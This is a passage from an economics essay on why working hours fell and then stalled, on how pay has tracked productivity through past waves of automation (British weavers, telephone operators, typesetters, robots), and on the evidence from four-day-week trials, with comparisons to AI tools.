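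Hours have also changed more suddenly than the long-run relation would predict. At an elasticity of −0.2, output per hour would have had to almost triple to produce the 19% fall in hours between 1913 and 1929, and it grew much more slowly than that. Higher wages may explain most of the fall in hours over a century, but war, labour shortages, strikes and new voters seem to have determined when much of it happened.

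### Keynes's fifteen-hour week

The British economist John Maynard Keynes expected far more free time than this. In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), he predicted that living standards in rich countries would be four to eight times higher in a hundred years. People would then have met their "absolute" needs, the ones they feel regardless of what others have, and would prefer to spend their energy on things other than earning. He thought most people would still need some work to be content, so he suggested three-hour shifts or a 15-hour week, with the remaining work shared "as widely as possible".

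Keynes warned of "technological unemployment", which arises when people find ways to save labour faster than they find new uses for it. He considered this a temporary problem.

Friedman, an economist at Harvard, shows that Keynes was right about output. In 2015, American output per person was on course to reach eight times its 1929 level by 2029. Until about 1970, Keynes also seemed to be right that working hours would fall. They had dropped from 47 a week in 1930 to just under 39, but then they stopped falling.

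Keynes would have been far too optimistic even without that interruption. If output per person rises eightfold while people work less, output per hour must rise more than eightfold. At an elasticity of −0.2, output per hour would rise about 13-fold, and the 47-hour week of 1930 would shrink to 28 hours. A 15-hour week would require an elasticity of about −0.35, a much stronger preference for free time than people have shown since 1870.

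Friedman attributes the end of the shrinking work week mainly to inequality. Output per person kept growing after 1973, but most of the gain did not go to the typical family. Median family income, adjusted for inflation, grew 2.8% a year from 1947 to 1973 but only 0.3% a year from 1973 to 2012. Average hourly pay for non-supervisory workers rose from $12.27 to $21.23 (in 2013 dollars) over the earlier period, then slipped to $20.13 by 2013. Without rising hourly pay, workers have no income effect leading them to work fewer hours.

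The timing fits well, and the effect could be large, based on Boppart and Krusell's elasticity. If hourly pay had kept growing by 2.1% a year from 1973 to 2013, as it had before, a 39-hour week would have shrunk to about 33 hours, close to a four-day week. With pay 5% lower, the same elasticity predicts just over 39 hours, which is roughly what happened.

Some other evidence does not fit. Inequality also rose in most of Europe, where hours kept falling. And well-educated Americans, whose pay did rise, became more likely to work very long weeks. The economists Linda Bell and Richard Freeman suggest this is because long hours help people move up the pay scale, and a steeper scale makes moving up more rewarding. Huberman and Minns looked for the same pattern before 1900 and found that greater inequality went with longer hours in the United States and Canada, with shorter hours in Belgium, Denmark,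 Britain and Italy, and with no clear difference in five other countries.

Another common explanation for why the American week stopped shrinking is that people wanted to buy more things. Hunnicutt argues that businessmen in the 1920s came to see leisure as a threat to growth and used advertising to persuade people to want goods instead. Keynes had recognized that people's desire to be better off than their neighbours might never be satisfied, but he gave it little weight in his forecast. The Kellogg's employees who wanted to keep up with their neighbours suggest that he should have given it more. However, consumption alone does not explain the timing, because the American week kept shrinking for 40 years after the advertising of the 1920s. This explanation also has to account for why Europeans, who buy many of the same things, chose longer holidays.

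People still want free time. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* cites a study of Swedish lottery winners, who earned about 10 cents less for each extra dollar of unearned income and kept earning less for years. People who become richer work less, but they use most of the money for other things.

Work has also become less unpleasant, so people may have less reason to avoid it. In 1870, nearly half of American workers were farmers or farm labourers, and today about 1% are. Friedman accepts that this matters but notes that most of the change came well before the 1970s.

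The American trend looks flatter when researchers count hours per person of working age than when they count hours per employee. Boppart and Krusell found that hours per employee, as employers report them, continued to fall by about 0.2% a year between 1970 and 2015, or around 9% in total. Hours per person of working age stayed level because many more women took paid jobs. A couple in which both partners work 38 hours a week does far more paid work than a couple with one earner working 45 hours, even though each earner's week is shorter.

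### Why Americans work more than Europeans

The economist Edward Prescott wrote in 2004 that Americans worked 50% more than Germans, French or Italians, and that they had not done so in the early 1970s. He compared hours per working-age person, including people without jobs. Per worker, Americans worked 28% more than Germans, 30% more than the French and 17% more than Italians in 2000, according to Huberman and Minns's figures.

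Prescott attributed the difference to taxes. If the tax on her last hour of work rises from 40% to 60%, the designer keeps $12 of her $30 instead of $18, so an hour off costs her less. The lower income would normally lead her to work more, but not if the government spends the tax revenue on services she would otherwise have bought. Boppart and Krusell think this could explain part of the gap. They add that American hours stopped falling around the time President Reagan cut taxes.

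According to *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), Alberto Alesina, Edward Glaeser and Bruce Sacerdote concluded instead in 2005 that European labour regulations, rather than taxes or culture alone, explain most of the gap. Unions in declining industries had campaigned for these rules with the slogan "work less, work all", hoping that shorter hours would save jobs. Huberman and Minns also found that weeks were shorter after 1970 where more workers belonged to unions.

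Regulation seems to explain the gap in working hours between Europe and the United States better than taxes do. High taxes would encourage people to work less in whatever way suited them, but much of the difference between Germany and the United States consists of days off. European governments required employers to give paid holidays, while the United States set no legal minimum. French law and German union agreements have also shortened the working week since the 1980s.

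Europeans already had more than twice as many days off as Americans, Canadians and Australians in 1900, so taxes and modern labour law cannot fully explain the difference in working time. Huberman and Minns also compare countries at the same level of income. Americans worked about 2,900 hours a year in 1910, when income in the United States reached $5,000 per person. The French worked about 2,050 hours in 1950, when France reached the same income. This comparison exaggerates the effect of country, because the eight-hour day had become normal in both countries by 1950.

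Huberman and Minns speculate that Americans worked more because they lived closer to their jobs and spent less time commuting. They also doubt that a government can change hours much by copying another country's policies, because people's habits have differed for so long. Henning (2019), in *The Logic of Another Time and Place*, uses the history of New Zealand to dispute their case against government action. The eight-hour day spread within a few years to countries with very different habits, so long-standing differences don't prove that law is powerless.

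### Washing machines and higher standards

Housework shows what can happen to saved time when no employer is involved. Electric washing machines and vacuum cleaners cut the time many chores took in the twentieth century. The historian Ruth Schwartz Cowan argued in *More Work for Mother* (1983) that housewives still remained about as busy. Families came to expect cleaner clothes and homes, and women took over work that servants, laundries and other family members had done. Domestic servants fell from 8% of the American workforce in 1870 to less than 1% today, according to Friedman.

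The economist Valerie Ramey later estimated that American women aged 25 to 54 spent only about six fewer hours a week on housework in 1965 than in 1900.

The larger fall in housework came later. Time diaries that Whaples reproduces show American women's housework dropping from 41.8 hours a week in 1965 to 30.5 in 1981. Many homes already had the main appliances by then, so the machines alone are unlikely to explain the drop. Over the same years, women's paid work rose by five hours a week and men's housework by about two. Many women with jobs could no longer spend as much time on housework as the old standards required. Women's paid and unpaid work together fell by six and a half hours a week, which also gave them some more leisure.

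A designer who uses an image tool to make ten drafts instead of three is like a housewife who washes the sheets more often. The extra drafts may be worth having, but they use up the time that the tool saved. Unlike the housewife, who could decide for herself when the house was clean enough, the designer also has to satisfy a client or a manager.

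## Pay in earlier waves of automation

People have mostly cut their working hours as their pay rose, but pay has not always risen with productivity. In early industrial Britain, real wages (wages adjusted for prices) lagged behind output per worker for decades before catching up. American pay grew almost as fast as productivity for a generation after the Second World War, and much more slowly after the 1970s.

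### Engels' pause

The economic historian Robert Allen named the British lag after Friedrich Engels, who wrote in the 1840s that industrialists were growing rich on the misery of wage earners. *Engels' pause* (Allen, 2009) divides the period into two halves.

| | Output per worker | Real wage |
|---|---|---|
| 1780–1840 | +46% | +12% |
| 1840–1900 | +90% | +123% |

By these estimates, real wages did not grow between 1800 and 1830. Profits rose from about 20% of national income in the late eighteenth century to more than 40% by the mid-nineteenth, while labour's share fell from about 60% to about half. By 1900, labour's share had returned to its earlier level.

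Allen thinks pay lagged because Britain needed decades to build enough capital. The new machines made workers more productive only if someone paid for factories and for housing near the jobs. Extra workers could not make up for missing buildings and machines. Allen puts the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour at about 0.2 in 1810, slightly below the 0.25 that Demirer and colleagues estimated for code and review. Because capital was scarce, its owners took most of the gain.

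Workers saved almost nothing, so the money for investment came from profits and rents. Allen estimates that investment's share of national income was roughly

0.196 × profit share + 0.138 × rent share.

This gives 7.5% with Allen's shares for 1780 (23.3% for profits and 21.4% for rents) and 9.3% with his shares for 1840 (38.5% and 12.5%). Higher profits therefore paid for more capital, and by about 1850 there was enough of it for wages to rise in line with output. When Allen removed population growth from his simulation, the pause disappeared, because the country no longer had to house and equip so many new workers.

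The model reproduces the timing well, even though Allen set it to match the actual income shares in 1770 and 1860 but not the path between them. It also predicts the broad trends from 1860 to the First World War, though with larger errors. Today's data centres also need enormous investment before they can raise anyone's pay, but companies can now borrow from savers all over the world, so the money does not have to come from a larger profit share.

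### The dispute over British wages

The length of the pause, and whether it happened at all, depends on which wage series is used. Allen took the 12% rise from the historian Charles Feinstein. Allen's own price index gives a somewhat larger rise. *Unreal Wages?*, by Jane Humphries and Jacob Weisdorf, reports a much larger one, as does the economic historian Gregory Clark. *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution* (Crafts, 2020) collects the estimates and compares them with a newer figure of 38.4% for growth in output per worker.

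| Series | Rise in real wages, 1780–1840 |
|---|---|
| Feinstein | 12% |
| Allen | 18% |
| Humphries and Weisdorf | 35% |
| Clark | 46.5% |

Clark's figures show pay rising faster than output. Allen replies that some of Clark's changes made the price index worse, and that even Clark's series shows a pause. Crafts also sees no good reason to prefer the two higher series. He uses Allen's wage figures but still finds a much smaller gap, with output per worker rising by 43.9% and real wages by 27.1% from 1770 to 1840.

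Crafts's main objection is that dividing wages by the cost of living measures how well workers lived, but finding labour's share of income requires dividing them by the price of what the country *produced*. Britain made and exported a great deal of cotton cloth, which kept getting cheaper, while its workers spent much of their pay on food. A weaver could therefore receive the same share of the value of her cloth as before, yet be able to buy hardly any more bread. Measured against the prices of British output, wages rose by 39.8% over the 70 years, nearly as much as output per worker.

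On this basis, labour's share was 55.8% in 1800 and 59.2% in 1840, whereas Allen estimates that it fell to 49%. Profits did grow, but at the expense of landowners, whose rents fell from 21.8% of national income in 1770 to 8.5% in 1860. Crafts concludes that slow productivity growth was the main reason wages rose slowly. Even in 1851, textiles, metals and machine-making employed only 13.4% of workers, and steam power added just 0.02 percentage points a year to productivity growth between 1800 and 1830.

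Neither side corrects for longer hours. Crafts estimates that output per worker rose by about 25% between 1770 and 1830. If Voth's central estimate is right and the working year grew by 30% from 1760 to 1830, output per *hour* did not rise, and real pay per hour fell by roughly 12%. Voth's margin of error is wide, but people who worked more days for slightly more money had not received much of a productivity gain. It seems fairly safe to conclude that pay lagged behind output per worker until about 1840, but not that labour's share of income fell by a large amount.

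### Two kinds of weaver

Average pay doesn't show what happened to workers whose jobs were mechanized. Mechanical spinning made yarn cheap, so demand for hand-loom weavers soared. Their pay rose from 75 pence a week in 1770 to 276 in 1805, although part of that rise was wartime inflation. Their number grew from 37,000 in 1780 to 240,000 in 1820. Then power looms spread, weekly pay fell back to 75 pence by 1830, and only 43,000 hand-loom weavers were left by 1850, according to the figures Crafts cites.

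In 1819 the economist David Ricardo told Parliament that machinery did not reduce the demand for labour, but he changed his mind soon afterwards. Acemoglu and Johnson's *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (2024) reports that the weavers' real wages more than halved between 1806 and 1820. Many weavers survived by working 18 hours a day, according to the IMF's *A New Industrial Revolution?* (2025). Similarly, a freelancer whose rate per picture falls has to make more pictures to earn the same amount.

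People who review code are now in a position somewhat like that of weavers in 1800. Tools have sped up the stage before theirs, so reviewers are scarce, which ought to raise their value. The shortage also makes it more worthwhile to build a tool that does the reviewing. At the smaller software company described earlier, AI reviewers were already filling much of the gap.

Bessen (2015) calculates in *Toil and Technology* that power looms eliminated 98% of the labour needed for a yard of cloth over the nineteenth century, so one weaver could produce about 50 times as much. Yet American factory weavers' pay barely rose between 1830 and 1860. By 1900 it had more than doubled, according to The Past Speaks' *Does the historical record suggest that today's wage stagnation is temporary?* (2015).

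Bessen's explanation is the skill weavers gained on the job. Mills hired people who had never woven, and they learned to keep several looms running at once. *More Machines or Better Machines?* (Bessen, 2008) attributes much of the labour saved to this learning rather than to new inventions. But for decades the machines and methods were not standard. Edmund Cartwright invented the power loom in 1785, and Bessen told Lee (2011), in *James Bessen on the Great Stagnation*, that it took about two decades to get looms into serious production and two more to standardize the knowledge. What a weaver learned in one mill was of limited use in another, so she could not get a better offer elsewhere until mills used similar looms, which Bessen dates to the years after the American Civil War.

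Weavers' pay rose sharply relative to other workers' pay, so the general rise in wages in those years explains only part of the increase. If Bessen is right, people who become good at using AI tools may wait some time for a raise, because the tools change every few months and workers gain little bargaining power from skills that employers cannot recognize or reuse.

### Shared growth, and the gap since 1979

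Takano's figures, a 93.2% rise in productivity and a 33.7% rise in pay, come from the Economic Policy Institute's *The Productivity–Pay Gap* (2026). They match its data exactly from the last quarter of 1979 to the first quarter of 2026. Starting three quarters earlier gives 88.9% and 30.7%, so the starting date makes little difference.

In the same data, pay kept closer to productivity in the postwar decades. From the beginning of 1948 to the beginning of 1973, productivity rose by 115% and pay by 94%. Then pay stopped growing. In the third quarter of 1997 it was still slightly below its level at the end of 1979, although productivity had risen by 22%. The whole 33.7% rise in pay since 1979 has come after that, while productivity grew by another 58%. The Conversable Economist's *Is the US Economy Having an Engels Pause?* (2019) compares recent American decades with early industrial Britain.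 The comparison best fits the 18 years to 1997, because pay has grown since then, though more slowly than productivity.

The gap looks wider or narrower depending on four choices. On three of them, the institute, a left-leaning think tank, picks the option that makes the gap look narrower.

| Choice that widens the gap | What the Economic Policy Institute does |
|---|---|
| Typical workers' pay instead of everyone's average | Uses average pay of production and nonsupervisory workers, about 80% of the private workforce |
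| Wages alone | Adds benefits |
| Consumer prices for pay, producers' prices for output | Compares pay with the consumption that output could support |
| Gross output | Subtracts depreciation |

The typical worker's pay is the right measure of shared prosperity, but average pay or the labour share is better for judging whether employers kept the gain. Suppose nine of the studio's ten staff earn $1,100 a week and the art director earns $2,100, which makes an average of $1,200. If output and payroll both rise by 25% and the director gets the whole pay increase, average pay has kept up with output and labour's share is unchanged, but the median illustrator has gained nothing.

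Benefits and price indexes make a large difference to measured pay growth. In Friedman's figures, given earlier, the hourly pay of nonsupervisory workers fell by 5% between 1973 and 2013. In the institute's figures, for what seems to be the same group, it rose by 16%. The institute counts benefits such as health insurance and probably uses a price index that shows less inflation. These differences very likely also explain the statement from Sanders's office that wages are lower than they were 53 years ago. With benefits included, they are about a third higher.

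The choice of prices affects how pay compares with output, as Crafts explained with cloth and bread. The United States produces many machines and computers, whose prices have fallen or risen slowly, while its workers spend much of their pay on rent and health care. If one adjusts output for the prices of what the country produces and pay for the prices of what workers buy, a gap opens between output and pay even where workers receive a constant share of every dollar.

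Subtracting depreciation from output matters because some output only replaces worn-out equipment and so isn't income for anyone. This correction will matter more if companies have to replace AI chips every few years.

The claim that pay has lagged behind productivity since 1979 holds up better than critics might expect, but advocates sometimes overstate it. According to *Wages, Inequality, and the Roots of America's Affordability Crisis*, published by the American Federation of Teachers, typical pay would be 43% higher if it had kept pace with productivity since 1979. But the same article reports that pay grew only 83% as fast as productivity in the three decades after World War II. If that ratio had held since 1979, pay would have risen by about 73% and would now be about 30% higher than it is.

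The Economic Policy Institute says the productivity gains that didn't reach typical workers went to highly paid employees and to profits. It blames governments for tolerating high unemployment, letting the minimum wage lag, failing to protect unions, cutting top tax rates and deregulating industries. The timing is consistent with this explanation, but many things changed around 1979, and a chart of pay and productivity diverging isn't enough to separate their effects.

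### Whether higher productivity still raises pay

Productivity growth can still raise pay even when pay lags behind productivity. The economists Anna Stansbury and Lawrence Summers tested this in 2017 by comparing periods of faster and slower productivity growth between 1973 and 2016. When productivity grew one percentage point faster, median and average pay grew 0.7 to 1 point faster, and pay for production and nonsupervisory workers grew 0.4 to 0.7 points faster. Something other than productivity held typical pay down throughout the period.

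If annual productivity growth rises by one point, as Furman expects, and the pay of the designer on $30 an hour responds like the median worker's in Stansbury and Summers's estimates, after ten years she would earn roughly $2 to $3 an hour more than she otherwise would. Those estimates are correlations across the whole economy, averaged over every kind of technology. A tool that replaces designers could easily do less for her pay than one that speeds up farming or freight.

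Stansbury and Summers also found little sign that the gap widened fastest when productivity was growing fastest, as one would expect if technology had caused it.

### What industrial robots did

The two best-known studies of robots seem to disagree. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo compared American local labour markets with different exposure to robots between 1990 and 2007. They estimated in 2020 that one more robot per thousand workers lowered wages by 0.42% and the share of the population in work by 0.2 percentage points. Georg Graetz and Guy Michaels studied industries in 17 countries from 1993 to 2007. They estimated in 2018 that robots added about 0.36 percentage points a year to productivity growth and lowered prices. They found no significant loss of total employment, although low-skilled workers' share of it fell.

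The productivity gain compounds to about 5% over 14 years, enough to shorten a 40-hour week by nearly two hours. One more robot per thousand workers lowers the weekly pay of an American earning $1,200 by about $5. Both effects are modest compared with what people now expect of AI.

Much of the disagreement arises because one pair compared towns and the other compared industries. When a car factory in Michigan replaces welders with robots, the welders spend less in local shops and look for other local jobs, which pushes down pay for people who never worked with a robot. Comparing towns captures that effect, while comparing industries mostly misses it. But cheaper cars benefit buyers everywhere, and a comparison of towns can include this only by adding assumptions. Acemoglu and Restrepo added them. Without them, their estimated wage loss is 0.77%, nearly twice as large.

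The countries studied also differ. Most of the 17 in the Graetz and Michaels study are European, with stronger unions and more job protection than the United States, and an average across all 17 could hide losses in one. Both results can be true, because robots could make industries more productive and goods cheaper while workers in the American towns most exposed to them earned less.

### Typesetters and designers

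Until the 1980s, a graphic designer who had planned a page needed a typesetter to turn it into something a printer could use. Apple's Macintosh, introduced in 1984, let designers do the typesetting themselves. A writer for the trade magazine PIworld recalls that a large New York advertising agency saved $100,000 on typesetting in its first year with the new software.

The number of typesetters then fell and the number of designers rose. *How Computer Automation Affects Occupations* (Bessen 2016) finds this pattern across the American economy since 1980. Occupations that used computers grew, partly by taking over the work of other occupations. The net effect on jobs was slightly positive, about 0.45% a year according to Anti-Dismal (2016), which reprints Bessen's summary. Bessen cautions that computers may not have caused the growth.

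Many typesetters learned the software and became desktop publishers, Bessen says in Boston University's *Automation Doesn't Mean Automatic Unemployment* (2020). This was a good move for a while, but the new occupation also turned out to be temporary. American desktop publishers earned a median of $17.60 an hour in 2010, when the government's *Desktop Publishers* page projected that their number would fall 15% over ten years. About 4,000 remain, compared with some 214,000 graphic designers, according to Singulariki's *Graphic Designers vs Desktop Publishers*. Desktop publishers' median pay is now about $53,600 a year. Prices have risen by more than 40% since 2010, so after inflation they earn almost exactly what they did then.

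Even the designers who took over the typesetting work did not do especially well. Bessen wrote in 2015 that the median designer's wage had been stagnant for 30 years, while the top tenth earned six-figure salaries. He gives the same reason as for the early power-loom weavers. As work moved from print to the web and then to phones, schools could not keep up, and employers paid well only for the few whose reputations proved that they had the latest skills. Typical American pay also grew slowly over those years, so the software does not fully explain the stagnation. But there is no sign that ordinary designers received the money agencies saved on typesetting.

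### The telephone operators

The best evidence on how automation affects workers in the automated job comes from telephone operators. In 1920, operators connected calls by plugging wires into a switchboard, one of the most common jobs for young American women. Over the next 20 years, AT&T, then the country's largest employer, installed automatic switches and dial telephones in exchanges serving more than half of the network.

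*Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024) compares similar cities that AT&T converted to dial telephones at very different times. Lawrence, Massachusetts, switched in 1924 and Lowell, ten miles away, in 1939. The study covers 2,845 cities with up to 100,000 people, of which 261 switched before 1940. It also follows individual telephone operators from one census to the next, using family trees to trace women who changed their names when they married.

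The number of young operators fell by 50–80% as soon as a city converted. Ten years later, former operators there were worse off than similar women elsewhere. Those over 25 were about 7 percentage points less likely to be working. Those who still worked were in occupations that paid about 5% less, and they were 10 percentage points more likely to have moved to a lower-paying one. The pay figures use the typical pay of each occupation because the census did not record individual wages until 1940.

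Younger women who would have become operators found other jobs, and their employment rate did not fall. In converted cities, operators' share of young women's jobs fell by 1.5 percentage points, while the share in secretarial work rose by about 0.5 points and the share in restaurant work by about 0.8. Women in their early twenties tended to become secretaries, who earned about as much as operators, while teenagers more often became waitresses, who earned less. Most of the extra secretaries worked in industries that had not employed any before, so employers seem to have found new work for people who had become easier to hire. Feigenbaum and Gross found no general fall in young women's wages, but they could not have detected a fall of less than about 10% with their data.

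Customers did not get the savings either. Telephone rates usually rose after a conversion, because AT&T cited the cost of the equipment when it asked local regulators for an increase. AT&T had few competitors in cities, so it did not have to cut prices, whereas rival studios using the same image tool would.

In the ADP payroll data, the early losses from AI have fallen on young applicants and hardly affected experienced workers, whereas at AT&T the existing staff suffered most. One reason may be speed. An exchange converted to dial overnight, while a company that adopts AI can stop hiring and wait for people to leave. The country as a whole had much longer to adjust. In *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, Feigenbaum and Gross explain that AT&T took nearly a century to replace its operators because so much of its business was built around them.

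More recent layoffs have hurt pay less. Bessen told Charter in *What history says about the risk of AI automating jobs away* that people who left firms that automated between 2000 and 2016 mostly found similar jobs without a pay cut, but spent time out of work first.

### Bargaining power and the direction of technology

Acemoglu and Johnson use the weavers to argue against what they call the "productivity bandwagon", the belief that higher productivity automatically raises wages. They think the effect on wages depends on whether the technology creates new work for people or only replaces them, and on whether workers have enough power to claim a share of the gains.

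The first condition depends on the difference between average and marginal productivity. Suppose an AI agent lets two illustrators produce all 100 of the studio's pictures. Output per illustrator rises fivefold, but a third illustrator would add almost nothing, so the owner has no reason to compete for one. If the agent instead let studios sell animated versions that each needed an illustrator to direct them, every extra illustrator would bring in money, and studios would have to compete for them. The MIT Stone Center's *Industrial Revolution and AI* (2026) applies the weavers' history to AI, and that history includes both cases. Spinning machines created work for weavers and raised their pay, but power looms then replaced them, and they had few other jobs to turn to.

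Crafts accepts that the weavers' losses were devastating but denies that they were typical. If labour's share hardly changed, early industrial Britain is a poor example of technology enriching owners at workers' expense. Lower-middle-class families, many of them in new kinds of work, also grew from 8.6% of the total in 1798 to 15.4% in 1846. Allen agrees with Acemoglu and Johnson that workers fell behind, but his model produces both the pause and the recovery from technology, saving and population, without including unions or votes. Bessen argues that the power-loom weavers lacked a skill that other employers would pay for. Such a skill is a kind of bargaining power, but it came from standard machines rather than from organizing.

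Workers' bargaining power can also give employers a reason to automate their jobs. High pay made it more worthwhile to replace hand-loom weavers. Cities where telephone operators had unionized were somewhat more likely to get automatic switches before 1940, although that link is statistically weak and AT&T had by then replaced the independent unions with its own. A union that wins a large share of the gains from AI may give the employer a reason to buy more AI tools.

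The case for bargaining power is stronger for the United States after 1979 than for Britain before 1840. Stansbury and Summers's second result counts against technology as the main cause of the American gap. Weaker unions are an obvious alternative, and competition from imports, which grew over the same years, is another possible cause. Even if Crafts is right about the averages, Acemoglu and Johnson give a reason not to be comforted by the eventual recovery. A hand-loom weaver who was 30 when pay peaked in 1805 was 65 by the time British wages began to keep up with output.

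## What trials of the four-day week show

Some employers have shortened the week at full pay without a law or a strike forcing them to. By June 2025, the non-profit 4 Day Week Global had run pilots with 245 employers, according to Axios. Most published results come from pilots that began before AI tools were common at work, so they show how far employers can cut hours without those tools.

### Closer to half a day than a full one

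The largest British pilot ran from June to December 2022. *The results are in* (Lewis, Stronge and colleagues, 2023) reports that 61 employers with about 2,900 staff took part. Employers had to keep pay at 100% and make a "meaningful" cut in hours, but could choose how. Some closed on Fridays, while others gave half the staff Monday off and the other half Friday. Staff at one restaurant averaged 32 hours a week over the year, with longer opening times in summer. In a few companies, managers could suspend the free day if staff missed their targets.

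When the pilot ended, 56 of the 61 companies were continuing with the shorter week. A year later, at least 54 still had it and at least 31 had made it permanent, according to Autonomy's *Making It Stick* (2024).

The average working week shrank by less than a full day, from 38 hours to 34 and from 4.86 days to 4.52. Some companies cut less than eight hours, and some people still did a little work on their day off. About 71% of staff worked fewer hours than before, but 15% worked more.

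British managers often named Iceland as their inspiration, although its trials did not give staff a whole extra day off either. *Going Public* (Haraldsson and Kellam, 2021) describes how Reykjavík's city council began a trial in 2015 with 66 staff at two workplaces, chosen because stress there was high. The trial grew to about 2,500 people, including playschool and care-home staff, and the national government began another with around 440. Most went from 40 hours a week to 35 or 36 on the same pay.

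The table shows how much output per hour must rise to keep output the same after each cut.

| | Weekly hours | Time saving | Rise in output per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| British pilot | 38 to 34 | 10.5% | 12% |
| Iceland | 40 to 35 or 36 | 10–12.5% | 11–14% |
| Full four-day week | 40 to 32 | 20% | 25% |

The British companies therefore had to find only about half the productivity gain that a full four-day week requires.

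### Effects on burnout and health

The most careful large study is *Work time reduction via a four-day workweek finds improvements in workers' well-being*, which Wen Fan, Schor and two colleagues published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2025. It covers 2,896 employees at 141 organisations in the United States, Canada, Britain, Ireland, Australia and New Zealand (Dolan, 2025, *Large-scale trial finds four-day workweek improves employee well-being and physical health*). Employees answered a survey before the change and again six months later. About 300 people at 12 companies that had considered a trial but not joined one also answered both surveys.

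Staff at the trial companies cut their week by about five hours on average, while hours at the 12 comparison companies hardly changed. Burnout fell at the trial companies, and job satisfaction, mental health and, to a lesser extent, physical health improved. None of this happened at the comparison companies. According to Great Place To Work, a workplace research firm, 67% of the trial employees had less burnout and 41% had better mental health. People who cut their hours most generally gained most. Better sleep, less fatigue and a stronger sense of doing their job well accounted for much of the improvement.

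The British pilot should not count as separate support for these results, because the same Boston College researchers surveyed employees at its companies, and their six-country sample very probably includes many of those companies.

Other research mostly finds effects in the same direction. *Exploring the health and well-being benefits of reduced working hours*, a review of studies of shorter hours at full pay, found significant gains in work–life balance in all 11 studies that measured it. Mental health improved in nine of 11, but general health and well-being in only seven of 12. None of the studies found significant harm.

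In Iceland, employers had offered shorter hours to 59% of workers in the two years before a 2021–22 survey. Of those who accepted, 42% said the change had reduced stress in their private life and 6% said it had increased that stress (Haraldsson, Kellam and Trickett, *On firmer ground*, 2024).

People who have tried a free day also seem to value it highly. Lewis and colleagues asked British staff who preferred four days how much more a new employer would have to pay them to work five. A fifth eight-hour day at the same hourly rate would raise pay by 25%. Just over half wanted more than that, and 15% said no sum would be enough. In the Washington records described earlier, the average worker valued an extra hour off at only 50–60% of an hour's pay. However, the British answers were hypothetical, and people often ask more to give up something they have than they would pay to get it.

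### How researchers measured output

The evidence that companies produced as much as before is much weaker. The companies kept such different records that the British researchers collected no common measure of productivity and asked for revenue instead.

Among the 23 companies that supplied enough data, revenue rose by an average of 1.4% from the start to the end of the pilot. The starting and ending figures both seem to come from months when the shorter week was already in force, so the comparison would not show any drop that occurred when the change was made. British consumer prices rose by about 4% over the six-month pilot, so revenue after inflation may have fallen slightly.

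In a second comparison, covering 24 other companies, revenue was 35% higher than in a similar period a year earlier. An extra day off is very unlikely to have caused such a large increase. Many businesses were still recovering from the pandemic in 2021, and fast-growing companies may be more willing to experiment.

Monthly sick and personal days fell from 2.0 per employee to 0.7, and resignations from 2 per hundred employees to 0.8. Too few companies supplied data for either change to be statistically significant. Managers rated the effect on productivity at 7.5 out of 10, where 10 was very positive.

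The six-country paper does not report company performance. Fan told Dolan that revenue, resignations and sick days had improved, but that she and her colleagues still had to account for seasonal changes and longer trends. The paper's closest measure of output is employees' own rating of how well they could do their jobs. Such ratings may be inaccurate, since developers in METR's first trial misjudged their own speed.

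In Iceland, Haraldsson and Kellam found that services and productivity stayed the same or improved in most of the workplaces. Cutting working hours did not raise overall costs for Reykjavík or the national government.

The best evidence on output may be that nearly nine in ten British companies kept the shorter week for a year, though they could have dropped it. Owners probably would not have kept it if they were losing a fifth of their output. They might have accepted a smaller loss in return for easier recruitment, and one chief executive said he would tolerate slightly lower profits.

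### Where the time came from

Companies in the British pilot had two months to prepare, with workshops and advice from employers who had already made the change. Schor told the software company SAP that a company's head or senior managers nearly always start the process, but that teams should work out for themselves how to save time.

Companies made meetings shorter and less frequent, with clearer agendas. They also cut down on emails, set aside uninterrupted hours, and automated routine reports. Repair staff at a housing association planned which materials they needed and made fewer trips to the supplier. Brewers at a small brewery timed each step on their phones, then set new production targets.

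Only two of the organisations the researchers interviewed hired extra people to make the shorter week possible. A few reduced their output, for example by giving up minor clients.

Staff made up some of the time by working faster. In the staff survey, 62% said their pace of work had increased and 2% said it had slowed. But only 20% reported a heavier workload, and average scores for work intensity hardly changed. The brewery's manager described his staff as busier but less stressed. In *The Biggest Trial Yet Confirms Four-Day Workweek Makes Employees Happier*, Fan told *Scientific American* that she had thought people might rush and feel worse, but she found the opposite on average.

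Some bad experiences do not show up in the average. At one larger British company, which seemed to have prepared little, several people struggled to finish their work, and some reportedly worked into the evening. Staff elsewhere missed chatting in the kitchen, and managers of creative companies worried about losing the ideas that such conversations produce.

The employment-services company Safeguard Global abandoned its compulsory four-day week after similar problems. Fortune's *Safeguard Global's four-day workweek looked like a win* (2026) reports that some employees worked longer from Monday to Thursday and burned out, while others secretly worked on Fridays. In practice, these employees had a compressed week or a five-day one. Reynolds, the company's chief executive, now argues in *I tried a 4-day workweek at my company and it failed* (2026) that the arrangement does not suit everyone.

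### Volunteers and the missing random assignment

All these employers chose to take part, probably because they expected to succeed. Nine of the 70 that signed up for the British pilot never started. The most common reason was that they felt unprepared. Others had trouble measuring performance or keeping staff, and two decided that shorter hours were not right for them. At least 77% of the 70 were still running a shorter week a year later, compared with 89% of those that started.

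The participating companies were also unusual. Two-thirds of the British companies had 25 or fewer employees, and the largest groups were in marketing and professional services. Such firms have many meetings to cut. One of the journal's reviewers doubted that "working smarter" could save much time in health care, where patients need someone present. Fan and colleagues replied that care providers and restaurants can benefit from fewer resignations, since replacing staff is expensive.

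Researchers found few differences between occupations in how the four-day week affected well-being. However, a smaller study of one public housing authority, *Evaluation of a Reduced Work Schedule and Housing Authority Employee Wellbeing*, found that managers and staff who dealt with clients struggled to use their time off. Over 18 months, participants felt less overloaded than colleagues who had not joined the scheme. Differences in stress were smaller and not statistically significant after adjustment for the number of comparisons.

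*Nature Human Behaviour* rejected the six-country paper in March 2024, mainly because it had no comparison group. The published reviews and replies show that Fan and colleagues responded by adding the 12 comparison companies, whose employees did not know the survey was related to a four-day week. That answers the objection that everyone's well-being might have improved over those months anyway. But the comparison group is only about a tenth the size of the trial group, and the researchers recruited it later than most of the trial companies. The comparison companies had also decided against a trial, perhaps for reasons that affect well-being.

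Staff on a shorter week may have given favourable answers because they wanted to keep it, and the comparison group cannot correct for this because people at those companies had no such motive. Fan and colleagues reply that trial staff did not give high scores to everything. Satisfaction with their time rose by two points out of ten, but satisfaction with money, relationships and life as a whole rose by only 0.5 to 0.8. This makes general exaggeration less likely, although staff who wanted to keep their day off might still have exaggerated how much it helped with time.

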